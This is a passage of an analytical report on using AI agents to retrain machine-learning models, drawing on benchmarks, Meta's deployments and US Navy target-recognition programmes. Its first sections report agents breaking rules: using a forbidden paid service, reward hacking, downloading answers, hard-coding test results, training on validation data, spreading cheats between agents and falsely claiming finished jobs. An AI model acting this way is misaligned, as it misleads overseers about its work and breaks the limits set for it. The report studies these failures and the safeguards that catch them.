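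Another violation involved a paid OpenAI service that the scoring program needed for some tests. The agents' instructions allowed them to use the service only for scoring. About two and a half hours into a creative-writing task, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the service. After several more hours of failed training runs, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text that the model could take into account. A retraining job that lasts for days would give an agent more time to lose track of its instructions.

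Repeating the instructions may not be enough. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports 2025 results for different wordings of a prompt. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Current models may obey better, but a force should still block forbidden actions in software where it can.

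Rank and colleagues argue that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, and point out that the highest scorer, Opus 4.6, was also the worst offender. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6 to Opus 4.6's 23.2, and had no violations. Flagged runs counted as no improvement, so Opus 4.6's lead did not come from any cheating that the audit caught.

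Newer models still break rules. Liu and colleagues kept the final tests hidden and ran the scoring in a separate container, an isolated software environment, but their audit still flagged ten of 48 runs for suspected violations. Each of the six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had at least one flagged run. Apart from the four on the test whose answer was usually D, no flagged run finished more than 2.8 points above the untouched model, and two finished below it. Hiding the final tests probably limited how much the agents gained by breaking rules.

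Public answers can greatly inflate an agent's score. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's research agent on 20 tasks from recent research, and it beat the best published score on 11. They read all the solution code by hand and found problems with five of those 11 results. For a set of questions about company finances, the agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score of 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. All five suspect results were on language or programming tasks, for which public datasets and ready-made models are plentiful. They found no problems with the agent's record-beating scores for predicting the properties of molecules, where it trained its models from scratch.

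Last week's photographs of striped trucks are not on the internet, so an agent couldn't download the answers. It might still find the answers if the force kept the test photographs on a drive the agent could read.

### Picking the luckiest model

Suppose an honest agent trains 20 truck detectors, each of which would find 80% of trucks in the field. It tests them on 100 photographs of trucks. The typical chance error in each result is

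√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or four percentage points. If the detectors' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would find about 87% of the trucks in the test on average. The agent would report 87%, and the drone crews would get 80%. Real detectors tend to miss the same trucks, which makes the exaggeration smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

Agents lose medals when they choose their final Kaggle entry by its validation score, because they sometimes pass over better models they have already built. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing by the real test score, which the agents couldn't see, would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

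The later AIRA2 study (Hambardzumyan and colleagues) changed how the agent's models were checked. The researchers split the labelled data once, at random, and gave the agent 80% for training. A separate program used 10% to score each attempt and the last 10% to choose the final entry, and the agent never saw the labels in either part. The agent's average percentile rank among human contestants was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When the agent made its own splits and reported its own scores, its average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and did not improve over the next 48 hours.

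The researchers blame noise in the agent's own checks for most of this difference. The agent could keep a weak model because the validation examples happened to be easy, and a bug in the scoring code could produce a perfect score that no later attempt could beat. With the fixed, hidden split, it made almost no difference whether the researchers chose the final entry using the 10% of the data that had guided the search or the 10% that had not. If the agent had been fitting its models too closely to the first 10%, choosing with the second should have given clearly better results.

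*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) also gives reason to trust the scores that honest agents report. Claude agents worked on eight datasets, including images and text, and could see each model's validation score but not the validation examples. The agents made up to several hundred attempts, and the validation scores stayed close to the scores on data that the agents never used. The agents did just as well when they were told only whether a new model had beaten the best so far.

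The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data. The agent had often trained on the validation examples.

A force would have far fewer examples than these researchers, whose classification tasks had at least 5,000 for validation. When the agent learns only whether each model is an improvement, Bertran and colleagues can guarantee that a score is wrong by no more than

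ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of validation examples, N is the number of different sequences of replies that could have led to the model, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 attempts, ε is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 100 photographs, the same formula gives 17 and 33 points. These are worst cases, and the usual error would be much smaller. Still, a force with 100 photographs could not be confident that a detector had reached a demanding pass mark.

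### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's code. In AIRA2, for instance, eight agents work in parallel and start from the best programs found so far. If one of those programs got its score by cheating, other agents may copy it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured cheating in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The study counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

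Agents in teams could also open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
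| A record with a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where it showed other agents how to pass the test, and a third of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would help.

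Cheating also carried over to new problems. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each retraining job with a fresh agent is therefore an easy precaution.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Within a few rounds, 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem, or 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends a lot on the task.

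How agents respond to a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

These experiments are harsher than most retraining jobs because no honest solution could pass, whereas an agent can usually improve a detector honestly. A military force could accidentally create the same problem by demanding 99% recall from a few blurred photographs and accepting any detector that reached that figure.

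Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start and spread without being planted. The technology site tbreak describes a study in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and fake solutions to the remaining problems spread through the shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and complained. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with no violations in PostTrainBench, so a model's good behavior on one task is weak evidence that it won't cheat on another.

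### Keeping the test out of the agent's reach

Much of this cheating is preventable. The best example comes from a working product that had to use an error-filled transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on this task. Each agent received 258 labelled recordings and a scoring program, and had up to an hour in each of three runs to improve its own solution.

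Codex's average error score was about a tenth of Claude's. But its programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed directly into the code, while Claude's had none. These numbers were largely memorised answers to particular recordings. Two of Codex's programs scored better than the official answers because two of the recordings had inconsistent labels.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the study with a hidden test set. They told both agents about it, stopped showing them the right answers after a failure, and isolated each run from the others. Codex stopped memorising, but because all the changes were made at once, it isn't clear which one was responsible. Codex's solutions now identified and divided the verses better than Claude's on the hidden recordings, although they missed one recording that was not a recitation. The best solution made about a tenth of the errors of the software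 that engineers had built by hand, and it has replaced that software in the product.

Other safeguards work too. In DeltaML-Bench, a different scaffold reduced the share of runs flagged for cheating from as much as 48% to zero. Bertran and colleagues detected overfitting by giving a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning method in at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), but no validation examples. If the new agent could not roughly match the original score, they treated the original score as suspect. The test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

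Rules, isolation and automated reviewers make cheating harder, but to measure how good a detector is, a force needs a test that the agent did not make. Hambardzumyan and colleagues needed people to prepare their hidden splits, and they expect agents to take over this step. An agent could divide a folder of photographs at random, but a random split of drone video would put neighbouring frames in both the training and test data and inflate every score. The force would not find out until it tried the detector on trucks from another flight, so it should set aside pictures from a separate flight before the agent starts.

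## What agents and engineers each do in company deployments

Several companies now use agents to improve models that customers depend on. These deployments add to the benchmark results because the companies can test a new model on live users instead of relying on the agent's score, and because their engineers have had to decide which steps to hand over to agents. Most of the detailed accounts come from Meta and concern the models that choose advertisements and search suggestions. The companies are describing their own systems, and they often report a gain without saying what they compared it with.

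### Three engineers for eight models

Meta described its Ranking Engineer Agent (REA) in March 2026. An engineer and the agent draw up a plan of experiments. Some ideas come from a database of past experiments, and others from a research component that studies the current model and proposes changes. An engineer approves the computing budget before anything runs. The agent then tests the ideas separately, combines the promising ones, and uses the rest of the budget on the best candidates.

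REA shuts down during long training jobs, and a background program restarts it when they end. If a job fails, REA consults a runbook of common failures. It drops jobs that run out of memory or whose loss explodes, tries to repair simple infrastructure faults, and changes the plan within limits people set in advance. It pauses or stops when it reaches the budget. It works only on ad-ranking code, and engineers control its access.

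Meta reports that three engineers using REA produced proposals for improving eight models. The same work used to take two engineers per model, or 16 in all, so each engineer covered about five times as many models. That figure comes from early adopters and is based on proposals, not improvements that reached users. It presumably excludes the engineers who built and maintain REA.

Meta's other headline figure, that REA "doubled average model accuracy over baseline" across six models, is harder to interpret because Meta specifies neither the baseline nor the measure of accuracy. The models are very unlikely to have become twice as accurate, because mature ranking models improve in small steps. For example, a month of experiments by Meta's search team cut its model's prediction error by about 3%. More likely, REA's changes improved the models twice as much as some other method did. If engineers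 usually improved a model by 0.5% and REA improved it by 1%, Meta could call that "2x".

REA also uses a system for writing kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a particular chip. According to Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), this system let an advertising model make 60% more predictions in the same time. The work took hours, and Meta thinks human experts would have needed weeks. A military force would need similar work to fit a bigger detector onto a drone's small computer.

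### An engineer between every two stages

Meta's September paper on A-MLE, a later system for the same kind of model, is more open about what goes wrong. An engineer checks the work at the end of each stage:

- After the agent proposes ideas, the engineer approves one or substitutes another.
- After it plans the experiments, the engineer confirms the list and the computing budget.
- After the runs finish, the engineer checks the results and the statistics.
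- After it writes a proposal, the engineer revises the text and sends it through Meta's normal review.

Gao and colleagues designed these checks to catch particular mistakes, such as invented code, before they waste a training run. The agent sometimes calls functions that don't exist. It has also abandoned a good idea after mistaking an infrastructure fault for a failed model, and promoted a model after one lucky run. Sometimes its improvement disappears because engineers have updated the model the agent was trying to beat. Weaker language models made up job numbers and falsely reported that they had finished.

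Some of these jobs could be automated instead of handed to people. Meta's engineers added a rule that automatically repeats a run when its results vary too much, which made lucky promotions much rarer. They also changed the retry procedure so that the agent could better tell a broken machine from a bad model. An engineer still has to step in when the agent runs out of retries.

Gao and colleagues give few absolute numbers. They say engineers completed "multiple times" as many rounds of experiments with A-MLE, and that its proposals passed review more often than the engineers' own. On one experimental model, the agent cut the prediction error by 0.44% when it explored a single idea and by 2.56% when it drew on several sources of ideas. Meta measured both gains offline, on stored data rather than live users.

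The A-MLE paper, which has 39 authors, is most useful to other organisations for its test of local knowledge. Three versions of the agent answered simple questions about one model's settings, data and infrastructure. A language model without machine-learning tools got 8% right, an agent with general tools got 16%, and A-MLE, which also had written procedures for Meta's systems, got 68%. A force therefore couldn't just install a general agent and expect it to run the force's own training system. People who know that system would have to write the procedures first.

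Gao and colleagues conclude that the scaffold affects reliability more than the language model does, but their own comparison suggests that this holds only when the model is capable enough. With the same scaffold, some models completed nearly all of a set of multi-step jobs, while others could not operate the system at all. A military force therefore needs a capable enough model, but GPT-5 was already good enough, and there are much stronger models now.

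A-MLE did best when it tried a technique that had already worked on a similar model. It struggled with models that engineers had recently changed, because its ideas suited the older version. A force that retrained its detector every week could cause this problem each time, unless the agent's records stayed current.

Meta has also given agents some work on data. Rath, Jindal and Verma (2026) explain in *The Thin Orchestrator* how Meta made a team of agents more reliable by giving less work to the router, which passes each request to the right agent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta splits one AI agent into 14 specialists after it hallucinated* that preparing a new column of data used to take up to four days and now takes less than an hour. This saves a lot of time on one step of the pipeline, but a column of advertising data usually records something the company already knows, so it is much easier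 to get than new photographs of an opponent's trucks.

### Specialists keep the most valuable models

EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models* (2026) summarises a further account that Meta published on 18 November. Agents assess which proven techniques might help which advertising models, rank them for engineers to review, help adapt them, and monitor hundreds of training jobs at once. With this help, engineers handled three times as many adaptations. The median computing needed for training fell to a quarter, but this figure covers only combinations of models and techniques that Meta selected and did not identify.

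Meta still has specialist engineers adapt techniques by hand for the models that earn the most money, because this produces the strongest results. In March, Meta reported a large productivity gain from REA, but it evidently doesn't think agents match its best engineers on quality. A military force might likewise assign its engineers to its most important detector and leave agents to maintain the others.

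Some of Meta's savings came from ordinary standardisation. Over two years, engineers organised many models around shared templates, so a technique that passed its checks on a template could be applied automatically to every model built from it. Meta says this and related automation cut engineering time per model by 92%. A force with ten slightly different truck detectors might gain as much from building them all on one template as from buying an agent.

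Meta says that even with templates and agents, it can take more than a year to apply every proven technique to every suitable model. EconoTimes does not break that time down, but each change must also stay within cost limits and then pass a live test.

### A thousand experiments and one live test

The search-ranking agents provide the best evidence that an agent's work can help real users. Their model ranks the suggestions that people see when they tap the search bar, before they have typed anything. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce a weighted sum of two prediction errors:

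score = 0.3 × error on clicks + 0.7 × error on what people do afterwards

In each round, an agent searched for ideas and chose seven changes. The system trained seven models in parallel, one per change, along with a repeat of the current model to show how much the score varied by chance. The system accepted a change if its model beat the repeat by at least 0.0005. Over 31 days, the agents completed 1,097 experiments, and the system accepted 325 (29.6%). The score, where lower is better, fell from 0.661 to 0.639, an improvement of 3.4%.

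Many of the 325 accepted changes may have been lucky rather than real improvements. Li and colleagues set the margin for acceptance at 0.0005, the average difference between past repeats of the same model. If those differences follow a bell curve, a change that did nothing would pass about 21% of the time. The engineers themselves describe the acceptances as decisions about where to search next, and some of the changes in the final model had made the score worse.

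In a live test lasting more than a week, Meta showed some users suggestions from the new model and others suggestions from the old one. People with the new model searched 0.23% more (95% confidence interval, 0.08% to 0.38%). The gain is small, but the system handles over a billion requests a day. The new model also made suggestions appear more slowly, which the agents' score did not penalize because it did not include speed. Meta's engineers judged the gain worth the delay.

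Two of the three obstacles that Li and colleagues name are slow experiments and stalled improvement. Each experiment in this campaign typically took about three and a half hours, though running seven at once eased that problem. The agents found their best model well before the end, and later rounds did not improve on it.

The most serious obstacle is that offline scores do not reliably predict results with live users. The score in an earlier version of the system had this fault, so engineers compared past offline and live results and chose the score's new weights to make the two agree. The final model then did well in its live test, which is encouraging, but this was one test of one model. The agents cannot tell which of their other improvements would have helped users.

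Engineers also intervened without stopping the agents, usually by editing the notes that the agents read at the start of each round. In the earlier version, an agent tried eight changes in a row to the optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts the model, and all failed. An engineer then directed it towards changes to the network's design. Engineers suggested ideas when progress stalled, and they tightened the training settings to keep the models practical to deploy.

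The campaign used about 360,000 hours of graphics-card time, which would cost roughly a million dollars at around $3 an hour for a rented card. Another 2,798 attempts failed or had to start again, nearly all because of temporary infrastructure faults, and software resubmitted them automatically. Fine-tuning a truck detector needs a tiny fraction of this computing. But a force cannot run a live test like Meta's whenever it wants to check a score, because it has to wait until drones with the new detector encounter real trucks.

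Developers of other recommender systems also use offline scores mainly to choose what to test live. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) reports that agents made 886 attempts at research proposals in ten days and delivered 262. AgentX's developers prioritized models for live tests if their offline gains were large relative to normal variation between runs.

### One researcher and a new language model

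The AI company Mirendil started from an empty code repository, whereas advertising agents start from a working model and a mature training system. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes how one researcher and a group of agents trained Mirendil-Base, a language model for programming, in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. The agents did more than 99% of the coding, experiments and debugging. The training data came from public code and web pages and included no licensed datasets or text generated by other models.

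Mirendil tested how well the model predicted code from seven repositories excluded from its training data. On average, the model ranked second, behind Kimi K3 and ahead of several other large models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. Companies normally employ large teams for this work, so the project is strong evidence that agents can do nearly all the coding even on a big, unfamiliar job.

The researcher still chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). Mirendil itself says the project falls short of fully autonomous improvement. The company had good reason to emphasise how little the human did, because it announced its $1 billion funding round three weeks after publishing the result. A count of code written or bugs fixed is a poor measure of the human's importance. If the researcher made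 ten decisions in three months and two of them saved the project, the agents' share of the work by that count would still be above 99%.

Salesforce's *VibeTrain* is meant to make it easier to start training a model. A user describes the desired model in a chat program and uploads data, and the agent handles chores such as launching the job and watching the logs. A military unit without programmers could probably manage the chat, but it would still have to supply suitable data and judge whether the finished model was any good.

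### Who does each step

| Step | REA | A-MLE | Ads workflow, November | Search agents | Mirendil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal or score | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers | Researcher |
| Label the data | Users, by their actions | Users, by their actions | Users, by their actions | Users, by their actions | No labels needed |
| Choose what to try | Agent and engineer | Agent; engineer approves or replaces | Agents rank; engineers review | Agent; engineers add ideas | Researcher |
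| Write code and run training | Agent | Agent | Agents, with engineers | Agent | Agents |
| Handle failed runs | Agent, within limits | Agent, then engineer | Agents help diagnose | Software resubmits | Mostly agents |
| Judge offline results | Agent; engineers review | Agent; engineer confirms | Agents and engineers | Fixed rule; engineer reviews final model | Researcher |
| Test live and approve release | Engineers approve | Normal company review | Engineers approve after live test | Engineers | Not yet in use |

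Agents do the largest share of the work in the middle rows of the table, as they did in the benchmarks. These companies could automate so much because, as the second row shows, their teams didn't have to send people out to take photographs or ask analysts to label trucks in images.

The table ends at release because these projects aimed to improve models that already worked, whereas retraining a detector usually begins when somebody notices that it has stopped working.

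### What agents can't do and what companies won't let them do

People do some of the jobs in the table because the company has chosen to have people do them. Final approval at Meta is mostly such a choice. Agents' changes to the advertising models have to pass the same live tests as engineers' changes, so the tests are not a response to agents' weaknesses. Limits on computing budgets and code access are also largely policy, since a company would want them for a junior engineer too.

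Agents can do more of the live stage than Meta's search team allowed. Li and colleagues describe a YouTube system that automatically trains, launches and monitors candidates, and has produced several successful launches. *A/B Agent* (2026) goes further into live testing. Its agent designs strategies for a recommender, and its developers compared them with experts' strategies on real users, with 10% of the traffic in each round. A company that can quickly undo a bad change to its suggestions can risk such experiments, but a military force that releases a bad detector may lose a drone or hit the wrong vehicle before it can withdraw the detector.

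People do other jobs because agents have done them badly. Meta's specialists still get better results than agents on the most valuable models. Engineers had to step in when an agent kept tuning the optimiser, and Li and colleagues say that their list of failed ideas makes such loops less likely but does not prevent them. Their agent also corrected its own mistakes unreliably, and once kept a harmful change through 18 more experiments before reversing it. At Meta, engineers also take over when an agent can't repair a failed run within a set number of retries, although that limit is partly there to save money.

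Choosing the score is harder to classify. Meta's search agents did not notice that their first score was misleading, but they had only offline results, and the problem was visible only in a comparison with live results, which engineers had. An agent with the same records might have found the problem and calculated better weights, but nobody reports having tried this. The role of Mirendil's researcher is similarly hard to classify, because the company did not repeat the project without a researcher.

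A force would have to staff these two groups of jobs differently. An officer with no training in machine learning could approve a computing budget, or decide whether a detector that has passed its tests may go into use. But someone who understands the models is needed to notice that an agent is repeating the same steps without progress, or that its score no longer reflects what drone crews see. Meta's three engineers could each oversee several models because such problems don't come up every day. An engineer in a force could likewise oversee several detectors, but if an opponent repainted all its trucks at once, all those detectors could fail in the same week.

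## How armed forces retrain target-recognition models now

Armed forces publish little about how they retrain their target-recognition models, and much of what is public comes from companies that sell them the tools. The most detailed account is of the US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. In 2023 AMMO cut the wait for an updated model from months to days. Engineers still trained the models, and none of the published accounts mentions an AI agent.

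### Why the mine detectors went out of date

The drones scan the seabed with sonar and cameras. Recognition software marks possible mines, and sailors check the images to tell explosives from harmless objects such as fishing traps. The software has the same weakness as a truck detector. Latent AI, one of AMMO's suppliers, quotes Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Campbell pointed out that the seabed looks different in the Red Sea than off Hawaii, and that opponents keep changing their tactics.

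The Navy reported in a January 2023 call for research proposals, Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, that its existing software suited an even seabed with few animals but had trouble telling targets from clutter in coastal waters full of marine life. When one bidder asked whether the drones' sensors would change, the Navy answered that they probably would, but that it did not expect the software to work on data it had not been trained on. In other words, the Navy expected to retrain the software for each new kind of data.

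Retraining the Navy's mine-detection models was slow mostly because of how the Navy monitored and updated them. According to Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, the Navy had no way to monitor its deployed models at scale, so it could not easily tell which ones were failing. It also updated the recognition software only when it serviced the hardware, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026). A finished model could therefore sit ashore until the drone's next maintenance period.

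### What the commercial tools do

DIU asked for proposals in May 2022, received about 30, and gave prototype agreements to five companies that autumn: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases. According to Verdict (2024), each had built and deployed its part by April 2024.

Three contractor teams work on the models, and each may see only certain data. Domino's platform gives them a shared workspace in a secure government cloud, where they can use the same computers and tools without exposing one contractor's data to another. The Kaggle agents never faced this access problem, which the platform solves before anyone trains a model.

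Fiddler's tool monitors the models by comparing incoming images with the training images and alerting developers when the two differ, according to Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*. It also maps the images, placing similar ones close together, so that developers can see whether the errors form a cluster. In one of Fiddler's examples, a model mistook planes in sonar images for ships. The tool helps show developers why the model made the mistake, which they then have to correct.

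Latent AI's tool fits a trained model to the small computer on the drone. The company reports that its version ran four times as fast and used 20% less power. Meta's kernel-writing agents do similar work, but Latent AI's product came out of ordinary software development. Chen (2025), a Navy captain, writes that the tools also track experiments, validate performance and record each model's lineage.

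All of this is ordinary MLOps. The tools quickly carry out steps that engineers have defined in advance and record what happened. If a drone starts missing a new type of mine, the monitoring tool can raise an alert and show the images, but a developer has to find the cause and decide how to retrain.

### Six months, two weeks or six days

The Navy tried the whole retraining cycle at an exercise in the autumn of 2023. Commander Eli Ford, a manager in the Navy's programme office, is quoted by ExecutiveBiz as saying that the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats, and sent the updated models back to the operators. DIU said this cut the time needed to update the models by 97%. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time fell from six months to a few days.

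DIU reports one interval, while Domino reports two, the time it takes to deploy a model to the drones and the time it takes to retrain one. Domino Data Lab (2024) gave two weeks for each in its June 2024 announcement, and six days for each in later accounts.

| Who reports it | What the interval measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, June 2024 | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days |
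| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Deploying a model to the drones | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Retraining a model | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Deploying a model to the drones | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Retraining a model | 12 months | 6 days |

Cutting six months by 97% leaves about five and a half days, which fits Domino's figure of six days but not its figure of two weeks. Yet DIU and Domino announced their different figures on the same day. Perhaps they timed different runs, or the process later got faster and Domino updated its number. Domino doesn't explain the change. Latent AI claims both a 97% reduction and an 18-fold reduction on the same page, and the latter would leave about ten days. Domino's accounts also differ on whether DIU's director or Commander Ford made one remark about updating the drones' software.

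In every version, the time falls from months to days or weeks, so these discrepancies matter less than the starting point of each interval, which nobody has published. If the six days of retraining begin when developers receive labelled images, they exclude the time spent finding the new mine, scanning it from several directions and labelling the scans. It is also unclear whether the two intervals overlap. If deployment starts only after retraining ends, a full update takes 12 days, compared with 18 months before.

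The figures also measure only speed. Commodore Shaun Lieb, who commanded the task force involved, said that the Navy remained confident in the updated models' performance, but the published accounts do not include how many mines the models found or how many rocks they misclassified as mines. A model that detected the new threats but no longer detected some of the old ones would show the same 97% saving. This is easier to check in an exercise than in a war, because the organisers usually know what they put on the seabed.

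### What the Navy bought next

The Navy was evidently satisfied, because in April 2025 it awarded Domino $16.5 million to run the tools as a long-term system. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reported that the work would expand beyond mines.

Domino received a larger contract a year later. The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) lists an award of $16.6 million for the first 12 months, with a total of about $99.7 million by April 2031 if the Navy takes up all four one-year options. The "$100 million contract" reported in headlines is therefore the maximum, and the Navy had committed to about a sixth of it. The notice describes the purchase only as machine-learning software for systems across the department and does not name AMMO.

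The link to AMMO comes from a Reuters story, which also connected the contract to Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. In Baird Maritime's version of the story, *US Navy awards $100m contract for AI-assisted minesweeping system*, Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, imagined drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic that had to move to the strait. He said the Navy could be ready in a week instead of a year with Domino's technology. The example is hypothetical and comes from the seller, and the Navy did not comment in time for the story. It is still useful because it covers the hard case, in which both the mines and the seabed are new. A week would be enough only if somebody already had sonar images of Iranian mines.

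### Who trains the models and who labels the images

Northrop Grumman, a defence company, SeeByte, an underwater-software company, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory develop the Navy's recognition models, according to ExecutiveBiz. DIU says the new tools let these developers concentrate on creating and refining models. Meta's arrangement is almost the reverse, because AMMO automated the steps around the experiments and left the experiments to people.

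The Navy has not published how many people work on AMMO, or how many hours they used to spend on an update. Its other contracts suggest it expects to need engineers for years. A notice copied by FedOps covers the recognition software for another mine-hunting sonar, the AN/AQS-20. The Navy planned to pay Northrop Grumman an estimated $5.3 million for engineering, testing and software support from 2026 to 2030. That is a little over $1 million a year, perhaps enough for a handful of engineers on one sensor's software.

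People have to install the tools. In a notice reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *US Navy SPAWAR to sole source Cloud Advanced Machine Learning Model Operations*, the Navy asked Domino for software and for engineering services to deploy, integrate and configure it. Meta's A-MLE needed similar preparation.

Less is public about labelling. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, Captain Jon Haase, who then managed the Navy's programme, said that developers could start on recognition once the data were "stored, labeled and accessible". Haase would have liked models that learn a new object from one example, or from none, but said that this was "not the world we live in". There is no published information on who labels AMMO's images or how long it takes them. Sailors already review the images after each mission, so they would be the obvious people to label them.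 The Navy's 2023 research call asked for software that could learn from those reviews.

Suppliers now sell tools that help with labelling. Latent AI claims that its artificial training images cut experts' labelling effort by 99%, but this is a sales figure with no published test behind it. The claim would be easier to believe for ships or trucks, whose shapes are on record, than for a mine that nobody has seen before. A reseller's page, Carahsoft's *Explore Latent AI Solutions*, describes a related product in which software suggests labels and people validate them.

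### Retraining in five minutes

A newer trial shows how short the training step itself can be. At RIMPAC, a large naval exercise, two US Navy helicopters hunted for an underwater threat off Hawaii in the summer of 2026. They dropped floating microphones into the sea, and a Lockheed Martin system called SensorMAX classified the sounds. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes what happened when the crews came across a new target:

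1. The microphones captured its sound.
2. Operators on the ground labelled it.
3. They retrained the model, which took under five minutes each time, according to Lockheed.
4. They sent a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted link.

The operators did this during the mission, and the account mentions no machine-learning engineer. That makes SensorMAX the best public example of a military unit retraining a model without specialists. Nothing in the account suggests that an AI agent was involved either. The operators appear to have followed a fixed procedure of adding a labelled sound, running the training program and sending the update. Engineers had to design that procedure beforehand, and it works as long as the next problem is another new sound. If the microphones were faulty, or the model kept confusing the new sound with an old one after repeated retraining, someone would have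 to change the program.

The five minutes also cover much less than AMMO's six days, since they measure one training run and Domino's figure is for a whole step in a process with several teams and security rules. Lockheed did not say how many runs a new sound needed, how the operators knew what they were hearing, or how accurate the updated model was. With several runs and some checking, the full cycle might well take hours. It would still be fast, mainly because the people who label the sounds also run the training and have a link to the aircraft.

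Ships have a harder time sending their data. In October 2026 Applied Intuition announced a contract to put cameras, infrared sensors and recognition software on five US destroyers. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026), the system records continuously, picks out useful clips on board and sends them ashore by satellite when bandwidth and security allow. Applied Intuition retrains the models on land and returns them over the same kind of link. An earlier prototype collected thousands of hours of recordings. Its developers left it unconnected to the ship's other systems to get it working quickly.

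No cycle time has been published for the destroyers, and the installation had only just been ordered. Software must decide which clips to keep, with no engineer aboard. If it kept mainly the clips in which the current model had recognised something, the vessels the model missed would rarely reach the people retraining it. A well-designed system would also send some clips at random, or let the crew flag a contact the software had overlooked.

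### Ukraine's footage and Maven in the snow

A navy has to find a new mine before it can collect images of it, but Ukraine has more battlefield video than anyone could watch. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 front-line drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. Developers can use such footage to train models to recognise Russian vehicles as they look now, including when they are muddy or camouflaged.

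Analysts have to label raw video before they can train a detector on it. Taking one frame a minute from two million hours would give 120 million pictures, and at ten seconds each, one person would need about 170 years of full-time work to label them. To update a truck detector, analysts would instead search for the few thousand frames that show the new paint. A model that already finds most trucks could help, but it would help least with the trucks it fails to recognise, which are the ones they need. The footage makes frequent retraining possible, but it doesn't show how long an update takes to reach a drone.

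Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, provides a rare published measure of how changing conditions affect accuracy. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow. The models have surely changed since then, and these percentages do not separate missed tanks from false alarms. Still, the programme had been running for about seven years, and snow is a foreseeable change that no opponent designed.

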